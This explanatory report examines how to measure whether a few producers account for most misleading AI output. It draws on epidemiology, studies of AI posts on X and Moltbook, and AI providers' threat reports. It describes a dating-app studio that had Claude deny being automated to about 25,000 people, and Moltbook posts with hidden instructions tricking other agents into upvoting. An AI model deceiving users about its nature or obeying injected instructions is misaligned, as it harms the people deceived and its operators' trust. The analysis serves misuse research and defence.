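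Chance alone can make misleading items look heavily concentrated. If 200 misleading items fell at random on 1,000 identical keys, about 819 keys would have none, 164 would have one and 17 would have two or more. The top tenth of keys would therefore have about 59% of the items, even though no key was more prone to mislead than any other. Leaving out the empty keys reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the top tenth of the remaining keys would still have about 18% of the items, rather than the 10% expected from an even spread. Chalfin and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that count only streets with at least one crime.

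### The dispersion parameter from epidemiology

Social media researchers borrowed the word "superspreader" from epidemiology, which has its own measure of concentration. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) argued that R, the average number of people each patient infects, can hide large differences between patients. During the SARS outbreak, for example, some people infected unusually many others.

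Epidemiologists often describe these differences with the negative binomial distribution, which has a mean, R, and a dispersion parameter, k. The variance in the number of people each patient infects is:

R + R²/k

The first term is the variation that would arise by chance if all patients were equally infectious. The second is the extra variation from real differences between them, so a smaller k means more concentration. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated k at about 0.1, which implies that around 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of further infections. With an R of 2.5, this value of k also implies that about 72% of patients infected nobody. The estimate is inferred from the size of outbreaks in different countries, not from observations of who infected whom.

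One can fit the same distribution to the output of API keys, and its separate term for chance helps when misleading items are rare. But k is as sensitive to splitting as the Gini coefficient is. A rough estimate of k is the square of the mean divided by the difference between the variance and the mean, which is about 0.2 for the ten keys and nearly 4 after the largest is split.

In epidemiology, k describes onward infections, and the nearest equivalent online is how often other people repeat an item. A key that produces 150 articles nobody reads has caused nothing equivalent to an infection. The retweet counts of DeVerna and colleagues are much closer to infections than any count of AI output, so comparing a k for production with the k of a disease would be a mistake.

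### Is misleading output more concentrated than output in general?

Every claim about concentration needs this comparison because a few customers account for most AI use. Xiang and colleagues examined 48 hours of requests to one of Alibaba's models and found that 29 of 2,412 clients, or 1.2%, sent 90% of them. If every client's requests led to misleading output at the same rate, those 29 clients would also produce about 90% of the misleading output. About 1% of a service's customers could therefore produce 90% of its misleading output even if none of them were unusually deceptive.

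For another model, DeepSeek-R1, the top 10 of 25,913 clients sent half the requests. Xiang and colleagues describe this as less skewed because the biggest clients had a smaller share of the traffic. Yet those ten were only 0.04% of all clients, so a headline writer could easily present this as the more extreme result.

A simple way to make the comparison is to divide a producer's share of misleading output by its share of all output. In the ten-key example, suppose the nine smaller keys together produced 5,000 outputs, of which 50 were misleading. If the largest key produced 15,000 outputs, it accounts for 75% of both misleading output and all output, a ratio of 1. Its rate of misleading outputs is 1%, the same as for the other keys combined. If it produced only 300 outputs, half of them were misleading, and the ratio is about 13.

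The two cases call for different responses. Blocking the key would remove 75% of the misleading output in both, but it would also remove 14,850 harmless outputs in the first case, compared with 150 in the second. The first key probably belongs to a popular app whose developer should fix something, and the second to somebody who intends to deceive. However, an actor could lower the ratio by generating thousands of harmless outputs as cover, a possibility DeVerna and colleagues raise for accounts on Twitter.

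To check whether a high ratio is due to chance, a provider could adapt the method of Chalfin and colleagues by assigning the misleading items to keys at random, with each key's chances proportional to its total output. If the real top share is much higher than in these simulations, misleading output is more concentrated than use. The size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance, because with enough data even a trivial gap will be significant.

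Outsiders can rarely do any of this, as they don't know how much each customer produces in total. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for Twitter only because they had the panel's tweets on hundreds of other topics.

### How labelling errors create heavy producers

Nobody can read millions of outputs, so large studies rely on software to label them, and the software makes mistakes. Even if its error rate is the same for every producer, those with the most outputs will have the most mislabeled ones.

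Suppose a provider has 100 keys. One belongs to a popular homework app and returns 100,000 answers, none of them misleading. The other 99 return 100 outputs each, of which 5 are misleading. The labelling software catches every misleading output but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 2,000 of the homework app's answers. For the other keys together, it correctly flags 495 outputs and wrongly flags about 188. The app therefore accounts for 2,000 of the 2,683 flagged outputs, and the provider would wrongly conclude that 1% of keys produced about 75% of the misleading output.

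If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Let s be the proportion of misleading outputs that the software catches and f the proportion of other outputs that it wrongly flags. For a key with T outputs, the estimated number of misleading ones is:

(flagged outputs − f × T) / (s − f)

For the homework app this is (2,000 − 0.02 × 100,000) / 0.98 = 0, and for each of the other keys it is 5, as it should be. But the correction is very sensitive to f. If the provider puts the false-flag rate at 1.9% when it is really 2%, it will estimate that the app produced about 102 misleading answers, and the app will still seem to produce twenty times as many as any other key.

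In practice the rate won't be the same for everybody either. An app for writing satire or crime fiction will probably be falsely flagged far more often than one for translating invoices, and a careful deceiver may be correctly flagged less often. The study of AI-made posts on X in the next section also depends on labelling software, so the software's error rates matter there for the same reason.

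The best safeguard is to have people read a random sample of the flagged outputs from each top producer. This takes a few hours, and in the example it would clear the homework app almost immediately. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues did something similar when they read tweets from supposed bots and found that hardly any looked automated.

### A checklist for "x% produce y%"

1. What is the y% a share of? Posts, retweets, views, tokens and distinct claims can give completely different answers, as the dispute over the "Disinformation Dozen" showed.
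2. What is the x% a share of, and how many units is it? Look for the actual number, and check whether the total includes people who produced nothing.
3. Could several of the units belong to one actor, or could one of them be an app with thousands of users?
4. Who decided what was misleading, and did they judge the source, the claim, the behaviour or a breach of policy? If they used a list of sites, check its date.
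5. How many misleading items were there? If there were fewer items than units, ask how concentrated they would have been by chance.
6. What share of all output came from the same units? If it is also about y%, they are heavy users and may be no more misleading than anyone else.
7. If software did the labelling, did anybody read a sample of what it flagged from the top producers?
8. Did the authors pick the top producers before or after the period in which they measured y? Picking them afterwards always gives a figure at least as high.

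## What has been measured for AI-made posts on X and AI agents on Moltbook

No published study appears to have counted misleading AI output by producer. The closest measurements come from X and from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents do the posting. On X, one team searched for AI-made tweets during the 2024 US election campaign and counted them whether or not they misled anyone. On Moltbook, two teams have labelled harmful posts and looked at which agents wrote them, but nobody can tell from an agent's name who runs it.

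### AI-made tweets about the 2024 election

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 24.7 million tweets that matched keywords about the election, posted by 3.1 million users between July and September 2024. They judged 1.37% of the texts and 12.33% of the images to be AI-generated. They reported that about 3% of text posters posted 80% of the AI-made texts, and about 10% of image posters posted 80% of the AI-made images.

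Those figures, and the detailed counts below, come from the paper's February 2025 version. A revised version followed in May under the title *Synthetic Politics* (2025). Its title and abstract cover only images, and the abstract repeats the 12% and the 10%.

To find AI-made text, the researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model that is good at sorting texts into categories, on two sets of tweets. People wrote the first set about the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed. Four newer models wrote the second set as imitations, after being told to write a tweet on the same topic in the style of a Twitter user. For images, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each one was AI-generated, yes or no. It gave a usable answer for about 90% of the 2.46 million images.

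Both detectors got an F1 score of 0.96 in tests. The F1 score combines the share of AI-made items that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Three percent of whom?

The 3% in "3% of text posters produced 80% of the AI-made texts" cannot be a share of the accounts that posted AI-made text, even though the statement sounds like the findings about supersharers. Arithmetic on the published counts shows this.

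The detector flagged 1.37% of 24.7 million texts, or about 339,000. They came from 170,980 accounts, an average of about two each. If the accounts are ranked from most flagged texts to fewest, the top group that produced 80% of the flagged texts must include at least 60% of all the accounts, or about 103,000. The other 20% is about 68,000 texts, and every account has at least one, so at most about 68,000 accounts can fall outside that group.

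The 3% must therefore be a share of everyone who tweeted about the election, including the great majority who had no flagged tweets. This matches the counts, since 103,000 is 3.3% of 3.1 million. Members of this group posted an average of 2.6 flagged texts each in three months, which is too few to call them heavy producers.

The counts imply that 88,045 accounts posted about 275,000 flagged images, or roughly three each. By the same reasoning, at least 38% of those accounts were needed to produce 80% of the images. If the reported 10% is a share of the 379,025 users who posted any image, it comes to about 38,000 accounts with just under six flagged images each.

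Other headlines of this kind can be checked against the average number of items per account. If accounts that posted at least one item posted m items on average, the fraction of those accounts needed to reach 80% of the total is at least 1 − 0.2m. For 3% of the AI-text accounts to have produced 80% of the AI-made texts, the accounts would have had to average nearly five texts each rather than two.

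Among people who shared any fake news in the 2016 voter panel, about 7% shared 80% of it. For AI-made text, it takes at least 60% of the accounts that posted any to reach 80%. Chen and colleagues note that AI-made content was less concentrated than fake news but still call it highly concentrated, which their own counts for text don't support.

A few very heavy accounts may still exist. Every account counted posted at least one of the 339,000 flagged texts, so a small group could have posted at most about half of them, or about two-thirds of the flagged images. The published totals don't show whether any group came close to that.

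### How many of the flagged texts were really AI-made?

When only 1.37% of texts are flagged, most of the flags can be mistakes even if the detector is very accurate. If this detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written tweets, about 245,000 of its flags would be mistakes, nearly three-quarters of the total. If it wrongly flagged just under 1.4%, all of its flags would be mistakes.

The test results don't rule this out. Half of the test tweets were AI-made, so a detector that misclassified about 4% of the human tweets and 4% of the AI-made ones would get the reported F1 score of 0.96. Wrongly flagging 4% of the real human tweets would have produced about a million false flags, three times the total number of flags. The real rate must therefore be lower, but the test results don't establish that it is below 1%. The test tweets were also all about the 2020 election, and all the AI-made ones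 came from a single prompt. People who used AI to write about politics in 2024 will have used many different prompts.

Random detector errors would also explain why so many accounts had only one or two flagged texts. The average user in the data posted eight tweets. If every user had posted exactly eight and the detector had wrongly flagged 1% of tweets, 7.7% of users would have had at least one flagged tweet without anyone using AI. The measured share was 5.5%. Real users post very unequally, which lowers the expected figure, so this comparison doesn't prove that the flags were errors, but a large share of the supposed AI users may never have used AI.

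This means the study can't rule out strong concentration either. If three-quarters of the flagged texts are false positives scattered across ordinary users, a handful of accounts could have produced most of the actual AI texts without that concentration showing up among the flagged texts.

The image figures are more reliable because the detector flagged a much larger share. If it misjudged 4% of real images and 4% of AI-made ones, false flags make up about a third of the flagged images, and the true share of AI-made images is about 9% rather than 12%. However, the detector was tested on a fairly easy task, telling ordinary pictures from the web apart from AI images taken from Twitter, a forum for the image generator DALL-E and the website of its rival Midjourney. Political memes and heavily edited photographs are probably harder to judge.

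### The most retweeted accounts

Chen and colleagues also looked for superspreaders of AI-made content, using the h-index that DeVerna and colleagues had applied to low-credibility links. They considered only accounts with at least five tweets and at least one retweet, which left roughly a tenth of the AI-text accounts and 15% of the AI-image accounts. They called the top 1% of each group superspreaders, which gave 175 accounts for text and 128 for images. These numbers follow from the definition, so they are not evidence that AI-made content has few heavy spreaders.

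Of the 88 image superspreaders with a clear political affiliation, 64 were right-leaning and 24 left-leaning. The text superspreaders were almost evenly split, 77 to 74. Nearly 83% of the image superspreaders paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. That priority may well have brought them more retweets, and so a higher h-index, regardless of whether they used AI.

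The superspreaders also had higher Botometer scores than other accounts. Many image superspreaders clustered around 0.6, which the researchers took as a sign of automation, but a high score alone is weak evidence of that, as with the supersharers of 2020. Botometer also couldn't score accounts created after May 2023, when X shut off the data it needed, and one would expect to find automated AI posting among new accounts.

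### AI-made doesn't mean misleading

Chen and colleagues measured whether AI made an item but did not check whether its claims were true. If a volunteer asks ChatGPT to tidy up an accurate tweet about polling hours, the result is AI-made text that misleads nobody. A real photograph of a crowd with a false caption may mislead many people, but a count of AI-made images would leave it out.

The difference is probably large. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* covers 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and uses "deepfakes" for realistic synthetic media in general. Its detector classed 5.86% of the election-related images as deepfakes, most of them benign. Right-leaning accounts posted deepfakes about twice as often as left-leaning ones, often to defame someone or promote a conspiracy theory. Ranking accounts by how many AI-made images they post would mix defamatory and conspiracy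 posts with harmless ones.

It would make more sense to start from misleading posts and then find the AI-made ones. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* does this with 91,452 misleading posts from Community Notes, the system through which X's users add corrections to each other's posts. It uses a language model to detect which posts are AI-generated. Counting these by account would come much closer to identifying heavy producers of misleading output on X. The count would still miss misleading posts that nobody corrected, which probably had small audiences.

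### How unevenly Moltbook's agents post

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. A person adds an AI agent to the site by giving it a file of instructions. The agent then visits every half hour by default to read, comment and sometimes post. Every message is public and carries the agent's name, so researchers can count output by account, much as they could on Twitter. Several teams had done so within weeks of the opening.

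These studies got quite different Gini coefficients. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) gives 0.60 for posts but 0.93 for comments. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, calculated 0.75 for posts. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, got 0.84 for posts and comments combined, the same figure as Holtz.

| Study | Period | What the study counted | Gini coefficient |
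|---|---|---|---|
| *Let There Be Claws* | At most the first month | Posts | 0.60 |
| *Let There Be Claws* | At most the first month | Comments | 0.93 |
| *Let There Be Claws* | At most the first month | Posts and comments | 0.86 |
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Posts and comments | 0.84 |
| Goyal and colleagues | First two weeks, five communities | Posts and comments | 0.84 |
| Ayan | First 61 days | Posts | 0.75 |

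Most of the range comes from what each study counted. A few agents wrote an enormous number of comments, while posting was more evenly spread. Holtz collected about eight comments for every post, so a figure that combines the two mostly reflects commenting. The comment figure of 0.93 may be too low, because the researchers could retrieve at most 100 comments per post and so missed some of what the busiest commenters wrote.

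The length of the period also matters. Over two months, persistent agents build up large totals while others post once and disappear. In Ayan's data, the busiest agent wrote 10,235 posts and 29% of agents wrote just one. This buildup probably explains part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.75 for posts, though the site also changed its rules during those months.

Ayan found that 62.8% of posts on Moltbook were commands for creating or claiming cryptocurrency tokens. A typical one is a line of code that claims 100 units of a token. A program outside Moltbook reads the code and credits the units to the agent. Such posts aren't meant for readers, so they can hardly mislead anyone, and most of the agents that wrote them were not the ones that held conversations. According to the paper, the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of all posts and also 31.7% of the conversational ones. The exact match could be a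 coincidence or a copying error, so the figure for conversational posts needs checking.

When researchers collected their data can also change the count. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares two snapshots of the site and finds that Moltbook deleted 57,093 posts between them, 87% of which matched spam keywords. For 9 February, one of the site's busiest days, the earlier snapshot had 57,113 posts, of which only about 6,000 survived. Ayan's data have 371,221 posts for the same day, so two studies could differ by a factor of sixty in their counts for that day.

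### Agents compared with people on Reddit

Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities, on subjects such as philosophy, trading and technology, with Reddit communities of the same name over the same two weeks. The top 1% of Moltbook's agents wrote 47.7% of the posts and comments, while the top 1% of Reddit's users wrote 13.5%. The Gini coefficient was 0.84 for Moltbook and 0.47 for Reddit.

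Moltbook had 5,042 agents in these communities. The top 1%, about 50 agents, wrote around 700 messages each in two weeks, or about 50 a day. The top 1% on Reddit, about 800 people, wrote around 32 each. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 messages and the busiest person wrote 216.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of communities. The five made up a large part of Moltbook but a tiny part of Reddit, so a heavy Reddit user who posts mostly in other communities may look like an occasional poster. A third of the agents posted in at least two of the five, but only 0.5% of Reddit's users did. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and that they compared Moltbook in its first two weeks with a long-established site.

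Still, the comparison is the best available evidence that automation further concentrates output among heavy producers. On X, by contrast, where a person can use AI to write a single tweet, the flagged texts were spread over many accounts. This suggests that automatic posting affects concentration more than AI writing does, although the two studies are too different to prove it.

### Ten authors and a fifth of the harmful items

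Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, classed 688,418 of 2.49 million Moltbook posts and comments (27.6%) as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 141,258 of these (20.5%).

As with the API keys, the ten authors' share of harmful items needs comparing with their share of all items. Their harmful items are 5.7% of everything the researchers labelled on the site, but that figure leaves out the ten authors' harmless items. The researchers also report the percentage of each author's output that was harmful, so each author's full output can be calculated. The busiest author had 22,447 harmful items, which were 35.0% of its output, so it wrote about 64,000 items. Doing this for all ten gives about 276,000 items, or 11% of the total.

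The ten authors therefore wrote 11% of all items and 20.5% of the harmful ones. About half of their items were harmful, compared with a quarter of everyone else's. If their items had been harmful only at the average rate, they would still have written 11% of the harmful items, more than half of their actual share.

They also differ a lot from each other. The author in eighth place is on the list only because it posted so much. 23.6% of its output was harmful, which is below the site average. The author in first place was not much above average, at 35.0%, and its comments were nearly identical. The last two authors on the list posted almost nothing but harmful items.

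The authors ranked second to seventh look very similar. Each wrote between 21,000 and 25,000 items, of which between 63.5% and 65.4% were harmful, and their comments matched the topic of the post they replied to at nearly the same low rate. One operator might be running all six. If so, that operator wrote 13% of the harmful items on the site. The totals aren't enough to establish whether the six share an operator, but anyone with the underlying data could investigate.

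### Do these labels measure misleading output?

The harm labels match misleading content only loosely. "Toxic" covers insults, harassment and hate speech, which may contain no false claims. "Manipulative", which accounts for 63% of the harmful items, covers love-bombing (winning someone over with excessive affection), appeals to fear, hostility to humans and demands for obedience. "Malicious" covers scams, leaks of private information and instructions for abuse. Scams are clearly misleading, but Zerhoudi and colleagues give only combined totals for the ten authors, so we can't tell how many scams those authors posted.

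None of the labels depends on whether a claim is true, so an agent that calmly posted a fabricated news report could easily be labeled safe.

The labels may also be unreliable. Human experts annotated about 44,000 posts, and software then gave every other item the label of the annotated posts it most resembled. Items about the same subject tend to resemble each other, so the labels may partly reflect subject. The software classed only 0.22% of political items as safe and nearly half of the items about economics as malicious. An agent that posts constantly about cryptocurrency could therefore rank high even if it isn't trying to cheat anyone.

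10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used similar categories but a different method. A language model classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first weeks as harmful. Malicious posts were 1.48% of the total, compared with 7.2% of items in the other study. Some of the difference may be because the other study included comments, which 10a Labs did not classify. 10a Labs staff checked about 400 posts and disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative ones. They warn that this category may include too many posts.

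A propaganda label would be closer to "misleading". *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports on political propaganda across the site. But politics accounted for 0.3% of the items Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled, so even a perfect count of political propaganda would cover very little of what agents write.

The most relevant evidence on Moltbook is a small detail in the data from 10a Labs. The researchers sorted the malicious posts into groups by similarity, and the three largest groups were very different:

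- A trading-signal scam made up 6.13% of the malicious posts, or about 207, and came from two accounts.
- A group that the researchers named "Civilizational Collapse Prediction Misinformation" made up 5.36%, or about 181 posts, and also came from two accounts.
- A set of cryptocurrency scam links made up 3.32%, or about 112 posts, and came from 112 accounts.

Counted by account, the false predictions were extremely concentrated, but the scam links weren't concentrated at all, because each account posted only one. However, 112 accounts that each post a similar scam link once are what we would expect from one person trying to avoid notice. The accounts could also belong to 112 people who had the same idea, or whose agents copied it from each other.

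### How many people are behind the agents?

Gal Nagli, of the security company Wiz, examined an exposed Moltbook database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of almost 90 each. The number per owner varied widely, and one security researcher's agent had registered 500,000 accounts, a third of the total.

Most registered agents never post, so the ratio for active agents could be very different. But some owners seem to have used many accounts. On 9 February, 73,750 agents posted for the first time, according to Ayan, and 96% of that day's posts were token commands. An owner who can claim tokens with every account has a reason to open thousands.

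In the clearest case, 10a Labs traced 7,179 posts from a single day to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. Most repeated a slogan ending in "No more humans", and 4,999 of them appeared within one minute. The rest contained hidden instructions meant to trick other agents into upvoting or following. 10a Labs thinks one person probably ran both accounts. If its software classed all of these posts as harmful, a few hours of that person's work produced about 17% of the harmful posts in seventeen days of data.

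Grouping agents by owner could raise the share of the ten largest producers but not lower it, because ten agents have at most ten owners. The ten largest owners' share is therefore at least 20.5%, if the labels are right and every agent was under its owner's control. The share of a percentage group such as "the top 1%" could rise or fall, because grouping also reduces the number of producers.

Many agents also stop posting quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone inactive more than two days before the end of the dataset, which itself ended less than six weeks after the site opened. Two days is a long absence for a program that visits every half hour. Unlike a ranking of Twitter's supersharers, a ranking of Moltbook agents could be out of date within weeks, even if the same owners continued under new names.

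Finally, people may have written some of the posts that appear under agents' names. A person can post through an agent's account with a simple script, and the security hole at Moltbook let outsiders take control of other people's agents. 10a Labs cites an estimate from *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that most active accounts may involve human influence. This matters little for counting misleading posts, since a scam is misleading whether a person or an agent wrote it. It matters a good deal for counting producers. Moltbook's own database shows which agents share an owner, but the public posts that researchers collect don't.

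## What AI companies' records show about accounts and the actors behind them

Like the company behind Moltbook, AI providers have customer records that outside researchers lack. They know which account requested each output, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published investigations showing that the number of accounts can differ widely from the number of people behind them. But no provider appears to have published how much misleading output each customer produces.

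### What a provider can see

For each output, an AI provider may have details that a social media platform lacks: the prompt, the standing instructions about tone and target, the account or API key that sent the request, the exact time, and the billing details. Operators also use AI to plan campaigns, so Anthropic can often detect an operation before it has an audience.

Operators tell models things they would not post publicly. The man behind the Bangladeshi operation wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The Iranian propaganda staff Anthropic investigated hid their location when they signed up but repeatedly named their employers in prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of Chinese operators who uploaded a report on their own objectives and strategy.

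This is much better evidence of intent than a post is, but operators also exaggerate. In a Malaysian case, the operator's own software recorded millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify.

A provider doesn't always have the prompts, either. Some services offer "zero data retention", meaning nobody stores the customer's requests or the model's replies, so any misleading items in them can't be counted later. Anthropic found that a platform for life-science researchers had used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

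### Where the provider's view ends

Once text leaves a provider's system, the provider's investigators have to search for it as any outsider would. Anthropic found four people using Claude to write for Russian state media. It matched some of their text to published versions, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and copy that aired. It could not determine what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

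Actors also combine AI with other sources of content. OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a website full of academic articles. The accounts used ChatGPT to write social media posts linking to the site, but not to write the articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Someone who saw only ChatGPT's output would have seen little besides the promotional posts.

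Sometimes an actor uses models from several providers, and each provider can count only its own part of the activity. A Chinese app studio that Anthropic investigated used Claude to chat with users of its dating apps, a second company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures.

Use of open-weight models may leave no provider record. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) contrasts models accessed through an API, where the provider can detect and block misuse, with small language models, which an operator can run on an ordinary computer. Heavy producers have the most to gain from running their own models, since they avoid bans and per-request charges. If many do so, provider records will understate concentration.

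### Nine influence operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, each with a code beginning GTG, for "generative threat group". The reach ratings in the table use the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six.

| Operation | Claude accounts | Publishing accounts and outlets | Known output | Reach category |
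|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001: Russian operation in the Central African Republic | 1 | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Daily content, no total | Four |
| GTG-54002: French advertising agency | 1 | About 70 websites, 70 X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | At least 8,913 articles | Two |
| GTG-84005: Turkish company offering election manipulation in Malaysia | 1 | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | No total | Two |
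| GTG-24015: writers for Russian state media | 4 | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, plus Telegram channels | No total | Not given |
| GTG-34001: three Iranian propaganda institutions | 3 | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms, plus accounts elsewhere | No total | Three |
| GTG-54006: one man in Bangladesh | 29 | Channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, number unknown | At least 300 false stories, 1,500 headlines and 1,500 image prompts | Three |
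| GTG-84006: Iranian opposition group | Not given | Television, radio and social media accounts | No total | Two |
| GTG-54004: political campaign in Kenya | 1 | Accounts on one platform, number not given | Batches of 50 tweets, no total | One |
| GTG-84002: operation directed by the United Arab Emirates | 1 | About 300 social media accounts | No total | Three |

In five of the nine cases, Anthropic found only one Claude account. The eight cases with a known number of accounts involved 41 in total, 29 of which belonged to the man in Bangladesh.

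The output figures are too incomplete to rank the operations. Only two have totals, and these measure different things. The French agency's total is 8,913 articles that appeared online, while the Bangladeshi total is 300 stories that Claude generated, some of which may never have reached anyone.

Even the number of operations depends on how one groups them. Anthropic lists the three Iranian institutions as one case. It also lists the four writers for Russian state media as one case, although it refers to "all four operations". Counting each institution and writer separately would give fourteen operations.

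It is also unclear which outputs to count as misleading. Many of the French agency's articles were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant, so some of the facts in them were presumably true. But the agency published them under the names of invented journalists, which deceives readers about who wrote them. The Kenyan operator used the same template for politics and for shops, passing off a retail promotion as ordinary people's tweets. Those tweets are also misleading, though they have nothing to do with an election.

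### The largest producer in the report is not in the table

The Chinese dating-app studio, GTG-15001, produced far more misleading output than any total in the table. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for the studio, posing as more than 4,700 invented people. At least 25,000 real people talked to these personas. The studio advertised its service as fully human and told Claude never to admit it was automated, so essentially all of the messages deceived someone about who wrote them.

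That is about 265 messages for every article the French network is known to have published. The comparison is crude because a chat message is much shorter than an article, but a ranking limited to politics would leave out the heaviest known producer. Anthropic reasonably doesn't count this case among its nine influence operations, since the studio wanted money rather than political influence.

The case also shows why counting is hard even with access to the prompts. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic reports that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Software that judged messages one at a time would have had little basis for flagging any of the 2.36 million.

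### How one operation can look like many small producers

The French agency averaged about 127 articles per website, so no single site would stand out in a count by website. The Malaysian and Emirati operations follow the same pattern. The three operations' Claude accounts were connected to roughly 1,700 publishing accounts in total. Anyone using the methods of the Twitter research would count these as 1,700 producers, and could easily conclude that the content came from many separate sources.

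Claude did not write everything that those accounts posted. In the Malaysian case, the operator used Claude largely to build dashboards for running the fake accounts and a system for choosing which voters to target. A count of misleading text would leave out this work, because the code contains no false claims.

The Bangladeshi case could mislead a provider that looks at each account separately. The man's program asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic's totals therefore correspond to about 100 batches, or three or four for each of his 29 accounts, which is fewer requests than many ordinary customers make in an afternoon.

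These errors affect different data, so they don't cancel out. Spreading output over many websites makes public data look less concentrated, and spreading requests over many AI accounts does the same to provider data. A researcher who traced every Bangladeshi video to the Claude account used to write its script would solve the first problem but still count 29 producers.

### When the owner of a key is not its user

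Stolen keys make attribution even harder, because the records link the thief's requests to the keys' owners. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. His requests were mixed in with the owners' own. In a count by key, each owner would appear to have broken the rules occasionally, and the hacker would not appear at all.

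Anthropic's examples of stolen keys all come from hacking cases, so they don't show how much misleading content people produce with stolen keys. A provider may be able to detect some of this use. Xiang and colleagues found that the largest customers of Alibaba's cloud service behaved quite consistently over 48 hours, except in how many requests they sent. If requests from a large customer's key suddenly became much longer or their timing changed, somebody else might be using the key. A thief who sent only a few requests would be much harder to notice.

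Resellers cause the opposite problem. Anthropic found one account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Counting by account would treat them all as one very heavy user, even though one of them used the account for about an hour to draft a grant application.

Larger resellers run pools of thousands of accounts. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent about 56 in ten days, as someone who uses a chatbot a few times a day might.

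So the same traffic came from thousands of light users if we count accounts, but from one very large customer if we count organisations. The number of people who typed the prompts would also be large, though nobody has published it. Moonshot wanted to serve its customers and collect training data, not to mislead the public. But a propagandist who asked Kimi for fake comments could have received them from Claude, and Anthropic would have had no customer record for that person.

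One pool of accounts can serve more than one organisation. Anthropic attributed its largest case of unauthorised data collection to Alibaba, which used two pools of accounts. Some of those accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

In the Iranian opposition case, the shared AI system, called Viktor, gave each workspace its own memory files. At least four of its users worked for the group's official media outlets. Anthropic treats the activity as one operation because the same rules and approval procedures appeared in every workspace. But it could not verify how much central control there was, so the activity could count as the work of one producer, if the leadership assigned it, or of at least four, if like-minded people merely used the same tool.

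### How investigators link accounts to an actor

Shared infrastructure is often the most useful evidence. Anthropic traced the French agency's seemingly independent sites to one operator account because they ran on the same hosting under a single deployment identifier.

Timing can support a link between sites. The agency registered the domains within ten weeks, and on one day in September 2025 its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Dozens of unrelated newspapers would be very unlikely to publish the same text within minutes, even if they covered the same story that morning.

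Reused instructions can also connect accounts. The Emirati operator kept a master document of aims and gave it to the model in hundreds of sessions. If another account used the same long document, the two accounts would very likely be connected. But this evidence is getting weaker because operators share their methods. One of the people Anthropic investigated was building a course to teach his workflow, and his students' prompts might look a lot like his.

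Billing details seem more reliable, since two accounts that pay with the same card usually have the same owner. But people who create accounts in bulk often use stolen cards, and the match then leads to a victim or a reseller rather than the person who wrote the prompts.

Investigators therefore combine several kinds of evidence and say how sure they are. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that generated posts criticising American tariffs. It then found other X accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Some of these accounts reposted the tariff accounts' posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably one network.

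One of the tariff accounts had also posted images of the Philippine president that had appeared in an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI did not consider this enough to connect the two operations conclusively, which seems right because anyone can copy an image.

Linking the data-leak accounts to the network made it larger but added no AI output, because none of their posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. So a network with more publishing accounts doesn't always produce more AI output.

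### What wrong links do to the result

Missing a link between accounts makes output look less concentrated than it is, while a false link makes it look more concentrated. False links can distort the measurement a surprising amount because they form chains. If an investigator links account A to B and B to C, all three count as one actor, even though nothing connects A to C directly.

Suppose a provider compares 1,000 accounts that really belong to 1,000 different people. There are 499,500 possible pairs. If the provider's method wrongly links one pair in 500, it will make about 1,000 false links, or two per account on average. When such links fall at random, the share s of accounts that end up in the largest connected group is approximately the solution of:

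s = 1 − e^(−2s)

The 2 is the average number of links per account, and s is about 0.8. The provider would therefore conclude that one actor controlled about 800 of the accounts, and would probably report unusually high concentration. If the method wrongly linked only one pair in 10,000, it would make about 50 false links, most of which would create groups of only two accounts.

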